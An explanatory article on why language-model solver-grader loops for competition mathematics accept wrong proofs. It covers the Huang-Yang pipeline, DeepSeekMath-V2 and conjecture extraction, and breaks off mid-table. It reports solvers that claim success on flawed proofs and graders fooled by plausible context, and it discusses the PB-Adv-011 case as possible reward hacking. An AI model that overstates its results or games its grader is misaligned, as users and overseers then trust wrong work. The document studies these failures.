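# Why language-model solver-grader loops accept wrong solutions

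## How a solver-grader loop works, and a wrong solution that passed

A solver-grader loop is a procedure for getting a language model to solve problems it cannot reliably solve in one attempt. One call to the model, the solver, writes a solution, and another call, the grader (many papers say "verifier"), judges it. Further solver calls revise the solution until the grader finds nothing more to object to. Each call is a single request that takes in text and returns text, and nothing carries over to the next call unless the surrounding program copies it there. The same model often does both jobs. Sometimes the grader passes a wrong solution and the loop ends. Researchers disagree about why this happens and what would prevent it.

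The design is widely used. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training the Nemotron models for competition mathematics, lists several similar systems. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses separately trained models to write proofs, check them, and check the checks. Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, and has extended the method from school olympiads to research mathematics.

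Solver-grader loops are attractive partly because they give a model more room to reason. A single call allows only a limited amount of reasoning, and each further call provides a new allowance. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, observed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used its whole allowance of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) on the first draft of a solution to an olympiad problem. Loops also appeal because checking a proof seems easier than finding one. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that one therefore expects any given model to be a better grader than solver.

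In outline the loop runs like this:

1. The solver receives the problem and writes a draft.
2. The grader receives the problem and the draft, checks the draft step by step and writes a report of its faults, sometimes with a score. It has no answer key. If somebody had one, there would be little need for the loop.
3. The solver receives the report along with its own draft and writes a new version, which goes back to the grader.
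4. The program applies an acceptance rule, which is the condition for ending the loop with success. If the budget runs out first, the loop ends without a solution.

Huang and Yang call the grader's report a "bug report", and they accept a solution only after it passes five gradings in a row. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran this pipeline in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. In their runs, each failed grading sent the solution back for repair and restarted the count of passes. A run ended after ten failures in a row or after 30 rounds, and up to 100 runs proceeded in parallel until at least one returned a solution.

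The loop accepts a solution based only on the grader's verdicts. If the grader passes a wrong solution often enough, no other step in the loop can reveal the error.

### Why the test cases are proofs

When a problem has a short final answer, anyone with the answer key can check whether a solution's answer is correct. Models do this matching well. Luong and colleagues built a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the correct one, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. But a solution can reach the right answer through a bad argument. Luong and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers such that g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found that 5x works, and declared it the only solution. That answer is correct, but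 o3 gave no reason why a solution must have the form ax + b. A grader who checked only the final answer would pass this solution, but it would earn few or no points at an olympiad.

Many olympiad problems have no short answer to match, because they ask the contestant to prove a given statement. Grading them requires reading the proof, so a loop with a model as grader depends on how well that model reads proofs.

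The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, marks each solution from 0 to 7. Most solutions get either 5 to 7 points, if the contestant has essentially solved the problem, or 0 to 2, if not. Luong and colleagues use the same scale with four reference marks. A 7 is for a complete and rigorous solution, a 6 for one with minor errors, a 1 for a mostly wrong solution that contains some relevant result, and a 0 for the rest. Their human experts could also give the marks in between.

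They used this scale to build IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a 30-problem benchmark that much of the evidence about loops comes from. IMO medalists wrote 18 new problems for it, six are altered versions of 2024 IMO problems, and six are unchanged from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A system's score is its share of the 210 available points.

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so the benchmark comes with a model grader, ProofAutoGrader. This is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, the candidate solution, a reference solution and a marking scheme for that problem. The grader inside a loop has no reference solution or marking scheme. Across 14 public models, ProofAutoGrader's average marks on the advanced problems followed the experts' averages closely (a correlation of 0.93). But averages over 30 problems hide mistakes on single proofs. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader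 tends to mark too high, can be too harsh on correct but unusual approaches, and sometimes misses plain errors of logic. One such error amounted to concluding that B is at least C because A is at least B and A is at least C. A mark of 7 out of 7 from ProofAutoGrader is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a proof is correct, and Luong and colleagues advise using the tool alongside human graders.

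### Counting the errors

A grader's false positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. To apply these terms to a seven-point scale, Dang and colleagues set a cutoff of 6. They count a solution as correct if human experts gave it 6 or more, and as accepted if the grader gave it 6 or more. A proof with a small error therefore still counts as correct.

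If the grader rejects a correct solution, the loop gives the solver another round, which costs money and often improves the text. If the grader accepts an incorrect solution (a wrong acceptance), the loop may stop and return it to the user. A user who receives an accepted solution will want to know what share of accepted solutions are incorrect. The false positive rate instead measures the share of incorrect solutions that the grader accepts.

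The difference can be large. Take a grader that errs 10% of the time in either direction, and give it 100 solutions to easy problems and 100 solutions to hard ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 80 | 10 |
| Incorrect solutions | 20 | 90 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 72 | 9 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 2 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 9 of 90 = 10% |
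| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 2 of 74 = 3% | 9 of 18 = 50% |

The grader is equally good in both columns. On the hard problems half of what it accepts is nevertheless wrong, simply because so few of the solutions were right to begin with. In general, if a fraction p of the solutions is correct, and the grader has false positive rate a and false negative rate b, then the share of acceptances that are wrong is

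a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p].

As p shrinks, this share approaches 100% for any grader whose false positive rate is above zero. People build loops for problems on which p is small, so the share tends to be high. The formula also assumes that a and b are fixed, but in a loop the solver rewrites its solution to meet the grader's objections, so rates measured on a fixed collection of solutions may not hold.

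Dang and colleagues name two ways a loop can fail. In a Cognitive Plateau, the solver makes some progress, but the grader keeps finding flaws, the solver cannot repair them all, and the grade stays roughly the same. In a Cognitive Well, the revisions settle on a wrong solution that both solver and grader judge basically correct, with the grader treating fatal flaws as minor slips. A plateau wastes the budget, but whoever runs the loop can see that it has produced nothing. A well is harder to notice because the solution looks finished and has a passing grade.

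### Problem PB-Adv-011

To study wrong acceptances in detail, Dang and colleagues ran Huang and Yang's pipeline once on IMO-ProofBench Advanced and marked its output with ProofAutoGrader. One accepted solution, to the problem labelled PB-Adv-011, scored 0 out of 7. The pipeline's grader had passed it five times in a row. Dang and colleagues print the solution in full, so anyone can check the text that the grader accepted.

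The problem concerns functions f that take positive real numbers to positive real numbers and satisfy, for all positive x and y,

y·f(y·f(x) + 1) = f(1/x + f(y)).

One such function is f(x) = 1/x, which makes both sides equal xy/(x + y). The harder part is determining whether there are any others.

The pipeline's text correctly proves this for injective functions, which never take the same value at two different points. Setting y = 1 in the equation gives f(f(x) + 1) = f(1/x + f(1)). If f is injective, the two inputs must be equal, so f(x) + 1 = 1/x + f(1). Writing k for f(1), this becomes f(x) = 1/x + k − 1. Substituting that formula into the original equation with x = 1 and simplifying gives (y − 1)(k − 1) = 0 for every positive y. Hence k = 1 and f(x) = 1/x.

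The text then uses three lemmas to prove a second result, that any solution with f(1) ≠ 1 is not injective. The first two show that the values of f grow without bound and come arbitrarily close to zero. The third sets y = 1 in the equation again to show that f takes the same set of values on the numbers above k as on the numbers of the form s + 1, where s is a value of f. If k ≠ 1, one of these two sets of inputs contains a point that the other lacks, so f must repeat a value. This result is also correct, but it adds nothing, because the first result already showed that an injective solution must be 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1. The lemmas and case analysis for this second result take up most of the written proof.

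The text gives no reason why a solution must be injective, and the problem does not allow this to be assumed. The argument therefore does not cover a function that solves the equation and takes some value twice, whatever its value at 1. The opening summary includes the sentence "I have not found a complete solution", a list of the two results, and a statement that the solver could not exclude non-injective solutions, the only step left. ProofAutoGrader's score of 0 is expected, since its instructions generally reserve partial credit for results named in the marking scheme.

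The first paragraph of this text shows how the solver arrived at it, because it replies to the bug report from the previous round. In the previous draft, the solver had claimed that f(1) = 1 holds for every solution. The grader rightly objected that the proof showed only that solutions with f(1) ≠ 1 are non-injective, and did not rule such solutions out. The solver could have responded by proving that non-injective solutions do not exist, which would have solved the problem. Instead, it agreed with the report, withdrew the claim and restricted the new version to what it had proved. This removed the objection without bringing the solver any closer to solving the problem.

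The instructions in Huang and Yang's pipeline make this outcome fairly natural. Huang and Yang tell the solver to present significant partial results rather than pass off an incomplete solution as complete, and they suggest wording that begins "I have not found a complete solution". The solver used that wording almost exactly. The grader's "sole task" is to find and report all issues in the text, in two categories: critical errors, which break the chain of logic, and justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the argument for it is inadequate. A true lemma with a sound proof contains neither, even if it leaves half the problem unsolved. The sample verdicts in the prompt cover a correct solution, an invalid one and a viable one with gaps, but none fits a sound argument that does not answer the question.

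Dang and colleagues then tested how much the admission mattered. They ran the same grader 20 more times on the full text and 20 times on a copy without the lines containing the admission and the list of the two results. The full text passed 6 times, and the shortened text never passed. If the deletion made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur in only about one in fifty experiments. The effect is therefore probably real, though the test used a small sample and only one problem.

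They conclude that when a text includes an admission that it is incomplete, this grader checks whether the stated lemmas are true but does not check the overall statement. They blame either the prompt or the model's failure to follow it, without deciding which. The prompt's wording supports the first explanation. But under the same prompt the grader rejected the full text 14 times out of 20, so the prompt allows the mistake without forcing it. The 20 rejections of the shortened text also show that the grader could detect the gap. The deleted lines had let it compare the proof with the solver's modest claims, and without them it could compare the proof only with the problem.

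It is also surprising that a text that passed only 6 of 20 gradings in the retest had earlier passed five in a row. If each grading independently had a 30% chance of passing, five straight passes would happen about once in 400 attempts. Twenty gradings give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, but even at 54%, roughly the highest rate reasonably consistent with the retest, the chance is below one in twenty. The most likely explanation is that the loop grades version after version and stops at the first streak of five passes, so some of the texts it returns will have had an unusually lucky run.

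Dang and colleagues describe the episode as a Cognitive Well and as a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Neither label quite fits. The solver followed its instructions for problems it cannot finish. Their definition of a Cognitive Well also includes presenting the result as basically correct, which the solver never did. Huang and Yang write that they hope for either a correct solution or a report of failure, and the text for PB-Adv-011 is a good report of failure. The fault lies in the acceptance rule, which counted that report as a success.

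This wrong acceptance is unusually harmless because the solver admits that the problem is still open. A person who opens the file learns this within a few lines, and a program could find the admission with a text search, without understanding any mathematics. The o3 solution described earlier has a similar gap, since o3 also solved the equation for only one convenient class of functions. But that solution ends by claiming to have found the unique answer, so a text search would find no admission. A grader can catch the error only by noticing that the argument leaves out every function whose graph is not a straight line.

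## The view that strict, repeated grading is enough

One explanation for the wrong acceptance of PB-Adv-011 is that the prompt was badly worded, and that the loop itself can be kept. On this view, a model can grade its own work well enough if its instructions are strict and the program asks for the verdict many times. Huang and Yang defend this view using prompts alone, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has defended it by training a grader.

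### Why checking should be easier than finding

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle takes a long time because one has to try many candidates, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. A model may be able to check a proof it could not have written, because it only has to confirm that each deduction holds, not discover the whole chain of deductions from the assumptions to the conclusion.

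This argument assumes that the grader only has to answer yes or no. Dang and colleagues accept the argument for that purpose but warn against using the grader's scores to measure progress. A grader that finds a gap may be unable to solve the problem itself, in which case it cannot tell whether one more line would close the gap or whether the gap is the whole difficulty. The argument also assumes that the proof consists of steps that the grader can follow and check, but a proof in English may not. If "it is easy to see that" precedes the hardest step, deciding whether that step is true can be as difficult as solving the problem.

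Strictness helps here because a strict grader can reject a proof when it finds a gap, without deciding whether anybody could fill it. This restores much of the asymmetry, but not all of it, because every readable proof skips some steps and the grader still has to judge which of them are obvious. Huang and Yang found that their grader sometimes flags steps that are barely more than trivial.

Dang and colleagues note that computer scientists have a formal version of this intuition, the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Roughly, NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and P contains those that it can quickly answer unaided. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, according to Cook's *The P versus NP Problem*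 (2022). Formal proofs are a good example of evidence that a computer can check quickly, since a program can check each inference mechanically. Cook points out that if P did equal NP, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

The theory of P and NP applies only loosely to proofs in ordinary language. Cook adds that even if P equalled NP, finding proofs that people can understand would still require an algorithm for recognising them. The theory also assumes a checker that never errs, but a grader that sometimes passes and sometimes rejects the same text, as happened with PB-Adv-011, must be wrong some of the time. The conjecture that P differs from NP concerns whole classes of problems as their inputs grow, so it does not predict whether a particular model will grade a particular olympiad proof better than it can write one.

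Experiments have given mixed results on whether models check answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that research on self-correction usually assumes they do, and cites one study that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions. The evidence is more favourable for mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard problems, and compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was higher on all but a few problems. This is encouraging, but a grader that called every step correct would make the two shares equal, because it would be right about exactly the steps that were correct. A higher second share therefore means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than right ones, and it could still have missed many of the wrong ones.

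### The Huang-Yang pipeline

Huang and Yang released their pipeline in July 2025 using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later added versions that use xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each version, a single model does every job, without web search, code or other tools.

1. **First draft.** The solver writes a solution under instructions that put rigour ahead of the final answer. Huang and Yang read a random selection of these drafts and thought them rather poor.
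2. **Self-improvement.** The solver reviews its own draft and improves it before any grading takes place. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning.
3. **Grading.** The grader writes the bug report. When it finds a critical error, it stops checking whatever depends on that error but goes on to any independent parts. When it finds a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. It must not repair anything itself.
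4. **Review of the bug report.** In this optional step the model re-examines each reported fault and deletes those that are not real.
5. **Correction.** The solver revises the solution. If it disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as an author does after a referee has misread a paper.
6. **Acceptance or rejection.** The program accepts a solution after five passes and rejects one in which critical errors or major gaps persist from round to round.

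The pipeline reviews the bug report to guard against mistaken objections, but its only safeguard against errors the grader overlooks is repeated grading. Huang and Yang write that their grader seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. They base this on long experience with the grader and give no measured error rates.

With each of the three models, the pipeline solved every problem of the 2025 IMO except Problem 6, where Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had already tested the same models without the pipeline. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the most promising one for human graders to mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Gemini's first successes with the pipeline on Problems 1 and 2 relied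 on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, but it later solved both without hints, using more computation.

The gap between these scores is large, but grading may not explain all of it. The pipeline also gave the models more computation, since each run makes many calls and Huang and Yang repeated runs to get a correct solution. The scores also come from different judges. MathArena's graders marked the single attempts, while Huang and Yang made their own count and offer the printed proofs as the main evidence for it.

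A better test was the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. MathArena ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd, so the pipeline also improved results under independent marking. But Gemini already earned more than half the marks without the pipeline, and wrong acceptances are rarer when more of the solutions are right to begin with.

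### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grading of graders

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek hold a version of this view, but they agree with sceptics on a good deal. They report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often call a proof valid when it contains obvious logical errors. They think such models are not yet better at checking proofs in ordinary language than at finding them, and they set out to create that advantage by training.

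They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed proof. They then trained a grader by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The grader's reward was 1 − |t − s|, where t was its score and s was the expert's.

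A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also produced these ratings, they are not an independent measure of the reports' quality.

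The solver needed similar treatment. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same call, it tended to claim success even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They rewarded it for an accurate self-assessment as well as for a good proof. Leaving aside a condition about format, the reward is

0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |t − s|)·m,

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, t is the solver's score for its own proof, and m is the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. Take m to be 1. A solver whose proof scores 0 then earns 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims a perfect proof. The full reward of 1 requires a proof that both solver and grader score as perfect. Admitting errors pays, but only errors that the grader also sees. A wrong proof that the grader passes can earn the solver the full reward too.

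For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a large search in which the final solver also acted as the grader. The search starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its gradings, preferably ones in which the grader found something wrong. The solver writes a revision for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds.

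Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It scored 61.9% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced.

Shao and colleagues add that all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 gradings, and that on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is the best evidence for the view because it concerns the acceptance rule itself, not only the number of problems solved. The evidence is thin, though, because the system failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests, which left few occasions when the rule could have accepted a wrong proof.

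Dang and colleagues estimate that the search could cost about 3,000 dollars a problem. They multiply 16 rounds by 64 proofs by 64 gradings to get about 65,000 calls, assume each call uses its full 128,000 tokens, and apply the price of the most similar commercially available model. Given their count of calls, this is an upper limit, and a search that succeeds early costs less. For the Huang-Yang pipeline, they put the limit at 1,920 dollars a problem and the usual cost at about 372 dollars.

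### What later systems kept

The systems of 2026 have mostly extended this design. Aletheia keeps the repeated rounds, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet released. The agent Rethlas adds a search for known theorems, tests claims on examples and counterexamples, and splits problems into smaller ones.

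*Turing Agent* (2026) describes two other systems that grade intermediate results. In Danus, several workers share a graph of established facts, and a separate grader reviews each entry. Ansatz also stores plans and counterexamples. Both systems accept intermediate claims when a language model approves them, without formal proof checking. This makes each grading error more serious, because other arguments can build on a false lemma once it is in the shared store.

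Other work has made the grading more elaborate. In OSVerify, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likens to a careful and strict referee, one agent proposes errors and another validates them, similar to DeepSeek's use of a second grader. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) makes the grader extract the same set of components from each step of a proof. No program checks whether the extraction is correct; the claim is that the attempt alone exposes hidden flaws. Dang and colleagues also use a strict grader and require three perfect grades before acceptance, but they do not think this is enough, and add a separate check of doubtful lemmas.

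### The objection that grader and solver share their mistakes

A grader may miss exactly the errors that the solver makes. If a model relies on a false lemma when it writes a proof, it may accept the lemma again when it grades the proof. Huang and Yang note that one model fills both roles in their pipeline, and suggest that a different model might catch a subtle error that the first one missed.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) offers indirect support for the objection. It tested models as both solvers and graders on 31 problems, with 91 proofs to grade. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between proof writing and overall grading performance was only 0.21. The 0.78 may partly reflect harshness rather than insight, since GPT-5.5, which did well at both tasks, also rejected many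 valid proofs. A comparison between models also cannot show that a model is especially prone to overlooking its own errors. Still, the results suggest that the models that write the worst proofs, and so most need a loop, are also the worst at rejecting invalid ones.

Defenders of self-grading can reply that more gradings would help. Repetition does help with errors that the grader misses only some of the time, because each grading is another chance to catch them, but it doesn't help with errors that the grader misses every time.

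They can also make the instructions stricter, and here the effect is large. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gave the same small open model, Qwen3-30B, a series of different grading prompts. Under a general prompt, 33% of the proofs that it accepted were correct. Under a stricter prompt called GIMO, 76% were. The published rates imply the following numbers for every 100 correct proofs in the test set, with a grader trained by reinforcement learning in the last row:

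| Grader | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 87 | 173 | 67% |
| GIMO prompt | 56 | 18 | 24% |
| Trained grader | 76 | 24 | 24% |

The stricter prompt removed about nine in ten wrong acceptances, but it also led the grader to reject almost half of the correct proofs. Training recovered many of those correct proofs without raising the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. But about one in four accepted proofs was still wrong, and it is unclear from these figures whether further gradings would catch the remaining errors.

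Developers can also keep training the grader as the solver improves, which is DeepSeek's main answer to the objection. New proofs contain errors that the current grader tends to miss, so Shao and colleagues add these proofs to its training data. In the last two rounds, a program labelled the proofs instead of experts. It had the first grader assess each proof many times and the second grader check every reported flaw. If the second grader confirmed none of them, the program labelled the proof correct. Because the second grader checked only reported flaws, the program could label a proof correct when the first grader had missed an error every time, and the next grader would learn to accept that error. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, so such errors were probably uncommon among the proofs they checked.

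## The view that doubtful lemmas should be isolated and checked afresh

Even with repeated grading and better training, the grader still reads a whole proof, in which a wrong step may sit among many sound ones. Dang and colleagues think this is itself a cause of wrong acceptances. They propose taking the doubtful step out of the proof, stating it as a separate claim, and having new model calls try both to prove and to disprove it. They call the first part of this procedure conjecture extraction.

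### How a plausible proof misleads its grader

A grader that cannot judge how serious a gap is may rely on the rest of the proof instead. If the rest is orderly and mostly correct, the grader may treat a fatal gap as a minor slip and give 6 or 7 points out of 7. Dang and colleagues call such a grader "contaminated" by its context.

If the program that runs the loop keeps only the highest-scoring drafts, it may also discard better ideas. A new idea can bring the solver closer to a solution but expose difficulties that the previous, vaguer draft never reached. The grader then lists more faults and gives the new draft a lower score.

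Dang and colleagues also suspect that revision makes the problem worse, because each round removes whatever the grader flagged until a model with limited computation finds nothing else to flag. They therefore give their solvers only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

Part of their evidence comes from Luong and colleagues' test of the Huang-Yang pipeline, which returned an accepted solution to 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-ProofBench Advanced but earned only 24% of the points from human experts. The single run by Dang and colleagues showed a much smaller gap between acceptance and grades. The pipeline accepted solutions to 15 problems, and ProofAutoGrader gave full marks to all of them except the solution to PB-Adv-011.

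Some of this difference probably comes from the number of attempts. The test by Luong and colleagues allowed up to 100 runs per problem, so its grader had up to 100 chances to make a mistake on a problem that the model could not solve. ProofAutoGrader's generous marking may account for some of the rest. PB-Adv-011 is a poor example of the diagnosis because its grader overlooked half of the problem rather than mistaking a fatal gap for a slip. Wrong acceptances are evidently common under some conditions, but showing that the surrounding proof causes them would require changing only the context.

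### From a stalled proof to a stored lemma

The pipeline starts with four solvers working in parallel. In each round of this first phase, three can build on earlier solutions and the fourth is given only the problem. A smaller model checks the drafts for evasive phrases such as "it is clear that" and, if it finds one, sends the draft back with an instruction to derive the step explicitly.

The grader then treats each draft as "guilty until proven innocent". Within a single call, the model plays several roles: critics list every possible gap, a defender argues that the gaps are harmless, and a chief grader decides. One version of the prompt classifies each gap by what is needed to fill it. If the solver's own earlier steps fill the gap, it is a slip and the draft loses one point. If filling it takes an idea from outside the text, it is a fallacy and the score is capped at 3. This gives the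 grader a rule to apply instead of relying on an impression, but applying the rule still requires some idea of how to fill the gap.

The pipeline accepts a solution that receives 7 out of 7 in each of three independent gradings. Dang and colleagues say they otherwise mostly ignore the scores, but the pipeline also uses them to choose which drafts to develop.

If no solution passes, the program gives the two best drafts to an extractor, which is another call to the same model. The extractor combines their ideas into one new proof and inserts a conjecture wherever it cannot close a gap by ordinary deduction. The proof must be complete if all the conjectures are true. It should use as few conjectures as possible, and at most three go forward for testing. For PB-Adv-011, the extractor would have to conjecture that every solution is injective. The missing half of the argument would then appear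 as an explicit claim that needs a proof, although it contains most of the problem's difficulty.

Dang and colleagues require each conjecture to make sense to someone who has never seen the problem. The extractor also writes the conjecture's negation, which is true exactly when the conjecture is false. The negation must repeat every definition because the solver that receives it will not see the original.

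Separate solvers now try to prove the conjecture and its negation, each in a fresh context. Both attempts follow the procedure of the first phase, with their own drafts and hostile grading. The pipeline stores a statement only if its own proof passes and the proof of its negation does not:

| Proof of the lemma | Proof of its negation | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Stores the lemma |
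| Fails | Passes | Stores the negation |
| Passes | Passes | Stores neither and marks the pair as ambiguous |
| Fails | Fails | Stores neither and marks the pair as ambiguous |

The published algorithm sets the pass mark at 7, and at 6 in a last repair stage. When proofs of a statement and its negation both pass, at least one proof must be wrong, because the two claims cannot both be true. The contradiction reveals an error by the grader without a reference solution, even if the grader would pass the faulty proof every time.

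A new round of solvers then attempts the original problem. All but one receive the stored results, the best earlier solutions and any partial progress on unsettled conjectures. The remaining solver receives only the problem, so that at least one attempt is independent of the earlier drafts.

The solvers must treat even the stored lemmas as unverified hints and prove any they use from scratch. A false lemma can therefore mislead a solver, but it cannot enter the final solution without a written proof for the grader to read. This is more cautious than Danus and Ansatz, which let later arguments build directly on approved claims. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a similar precaution. Its solvers receive "lessons" from other attempts, such as promising ideas, known gaps and approaches to avoid, but must prove every claim they use and may not cite an earlier attempt as authority.

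Extraction and solving repeat up to three times. If no solution has passed by then, the repair stage turns the gaps in the best solution into further conjectures and tries again. The pipeline returns its best solution even if that solution never met the acceptance rule. For harder problems, Dang and colleagues run the whole pipeline twice and use one more model call to choose between the results.

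### The lemma from PB-Adv-019

The task in PB-Adv-019 is to find every positive real number r such that n divides n(n + 1)r − B(n, r) for every positive whole number n. Here B(n, r) is the sum of the fractional parts of 2r, 4r, and so on up to 2nr.

Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number. The fractional part of 2kr is 2kr − ⌊2kr⌋, and adding these up for k = 1 to n gives n(n + 1)r minus the sum of the ⌊2kr⌋. The expression in the problem is therefore just the sum of ⌊2kr⌋ for k = 1 to n. Now split 2r into a whole number m and a fractional part α. The sum becomes

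m·n(n + 1)/2 + S(n), where S(n) = ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋.

If n is odd, then (n + 1)/2 is a whole number and n divides the first term. So n must also divide S(n) for every odd n.

Dang and colleagues report that their pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the following lemma:

*For every α strictly between 0 and 1, there is an odd positive integer n that does not divide S(n).*

If the lemma is true, α must be 0 and 2r must be a whole number. The negation, which goes to the other solver together with the definition of S(n), is:

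*There is an α strictly between 0 and 1 such that every odd positive integer n divides S(n).*

A single calculation cannot settle either statement. The lemma requires a suitable n for each of infinitely many values of α. The negation requires only one α, but that α has to work for infinitely many n. A solver trying to prove the negation might start with α = 0.7, which works for n = 1 and n = 3, where S(n) is 0 and 3, but fails at n = 5, where S(n) is 8.

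The lemma has a short proof. Because α is less than 1, ⌊kα⌋ either stays the same or rises by 1 whenever k rises by 1.

Suppose first that α is below 2/3, and let k be the first number with ⌊kα⌋ = 1. Then k is at least 2, all earlier terms are 0, and S(k) = 1. If k is odd, it is at least 3 and does not divide 1, so n = k works. If k is even, take n = k + 1. The next term is 1 or 2, so S(k + 1) is 2 or 3. If k is at least 4, k + 1 is too large to divide either number. If k = 2, the next term is ⌊3α⌋, which is 1 because 3α < 2. Then S(3) = 2, and 3 does not divide 2.

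Now suppose that α is at least 2/3. The difference k − ⌊kα⌋ starts at 1 and, at each step, stays the same or rises by 1. It also grows without limit, since α is less than 1. Let k be the first number for which it reaches 2, so that ⌊kα⌋ = k − 2. The first three terms are 0, 1 and 2, so k is at least 4. The terms before the k-th are 0, 1, …, k − 2, and therefore

S(k) = (k − 2)(k − 1)/2 + (k − 2) = (k − 2)(k + 1)/2 = k(k − 1)/2 − 1.

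If k is odd, k divides k(k − 1)/2, so S(k) is one less than a multiple of k and n = k works. If k is even, (k − 2)/2 is a whole number and k + 1 divides S(k). The next term is k − 2 or k − 1, which lies strictly between 0 and k + 1, so k + 1 does not divide S(k + 1). So n = k + 1 works, which completes the proof.

Someone who has never seen PB-Adv-019 can check every line of this without knowing what r stands for or what was tried in earlier drafts.

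### What a disproof adds

A bug report typically identifies a step as unjustified. The solver can then keep its plan and either give a longer argument for the step or, as with PB-Adv-011, claim less. A proof that the step is false is harder to work around because a false statement has no valid proof. Any plan that needs the step has failed, so the solver has a reason to look for another one. The grader also has less reason to call the step a minor slip.

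A proved lemma helps differently, by giving the next solver a result to build on. Dang and colleagues describe three examples, including PB-Adv-019, in which the pipeline benefited from a lemma it had proved. For a geometry problem, PB-Adv-016, the pipeline proved that three points in the figure lie on one line. This showed that three lines the problem treats as separate are the same line, which greatly simplified the proof.

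The attempt at a disproof also makes it less likely that a false lemma enters the store. Take a false lemma, and suppose that the solver writes a wrong proof of it that the grader accepts with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the other solver proves the negation, and the grader accepts that proof, with probability 0.5 (both numbers are invented). If the pipeline tested only the lemma, it would store the false statement with probability 0.2. With the two-sided test, it does so only if the attempt at the negation also fails, which has probability

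0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

With probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 the pipeline stores the true negation, and in the remaining half of cases it stores nothing.

The multiplication is valid only if the two attempts are independent, and they may not be, because the same model makes both. If it strongly tends to treat the false lemma as true, it is more likely both to accept a bad argument for it and to miss the disproof. In the worst case, the model can never disprove the false lemmas it wrongly accepts, and the probability of storing one stays at 0.2. The benefit also depends on how easy the disproof is. A false claim about all numbers may have a small counterexample that a solver finds immediately, but if a disproof is hard and the chance of finding it is only 0.05, the probability of storing the false lemma falls only from 0.2 to 0.19.

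The two-sided test has a further advantage when most of the extracted lemmas are false. Suppose that 10 lemmas out of 100 are true, and that the same two probabilities hold for every true and every false statement, again independently:

| | Stored with a one-sided test | Stored with a two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
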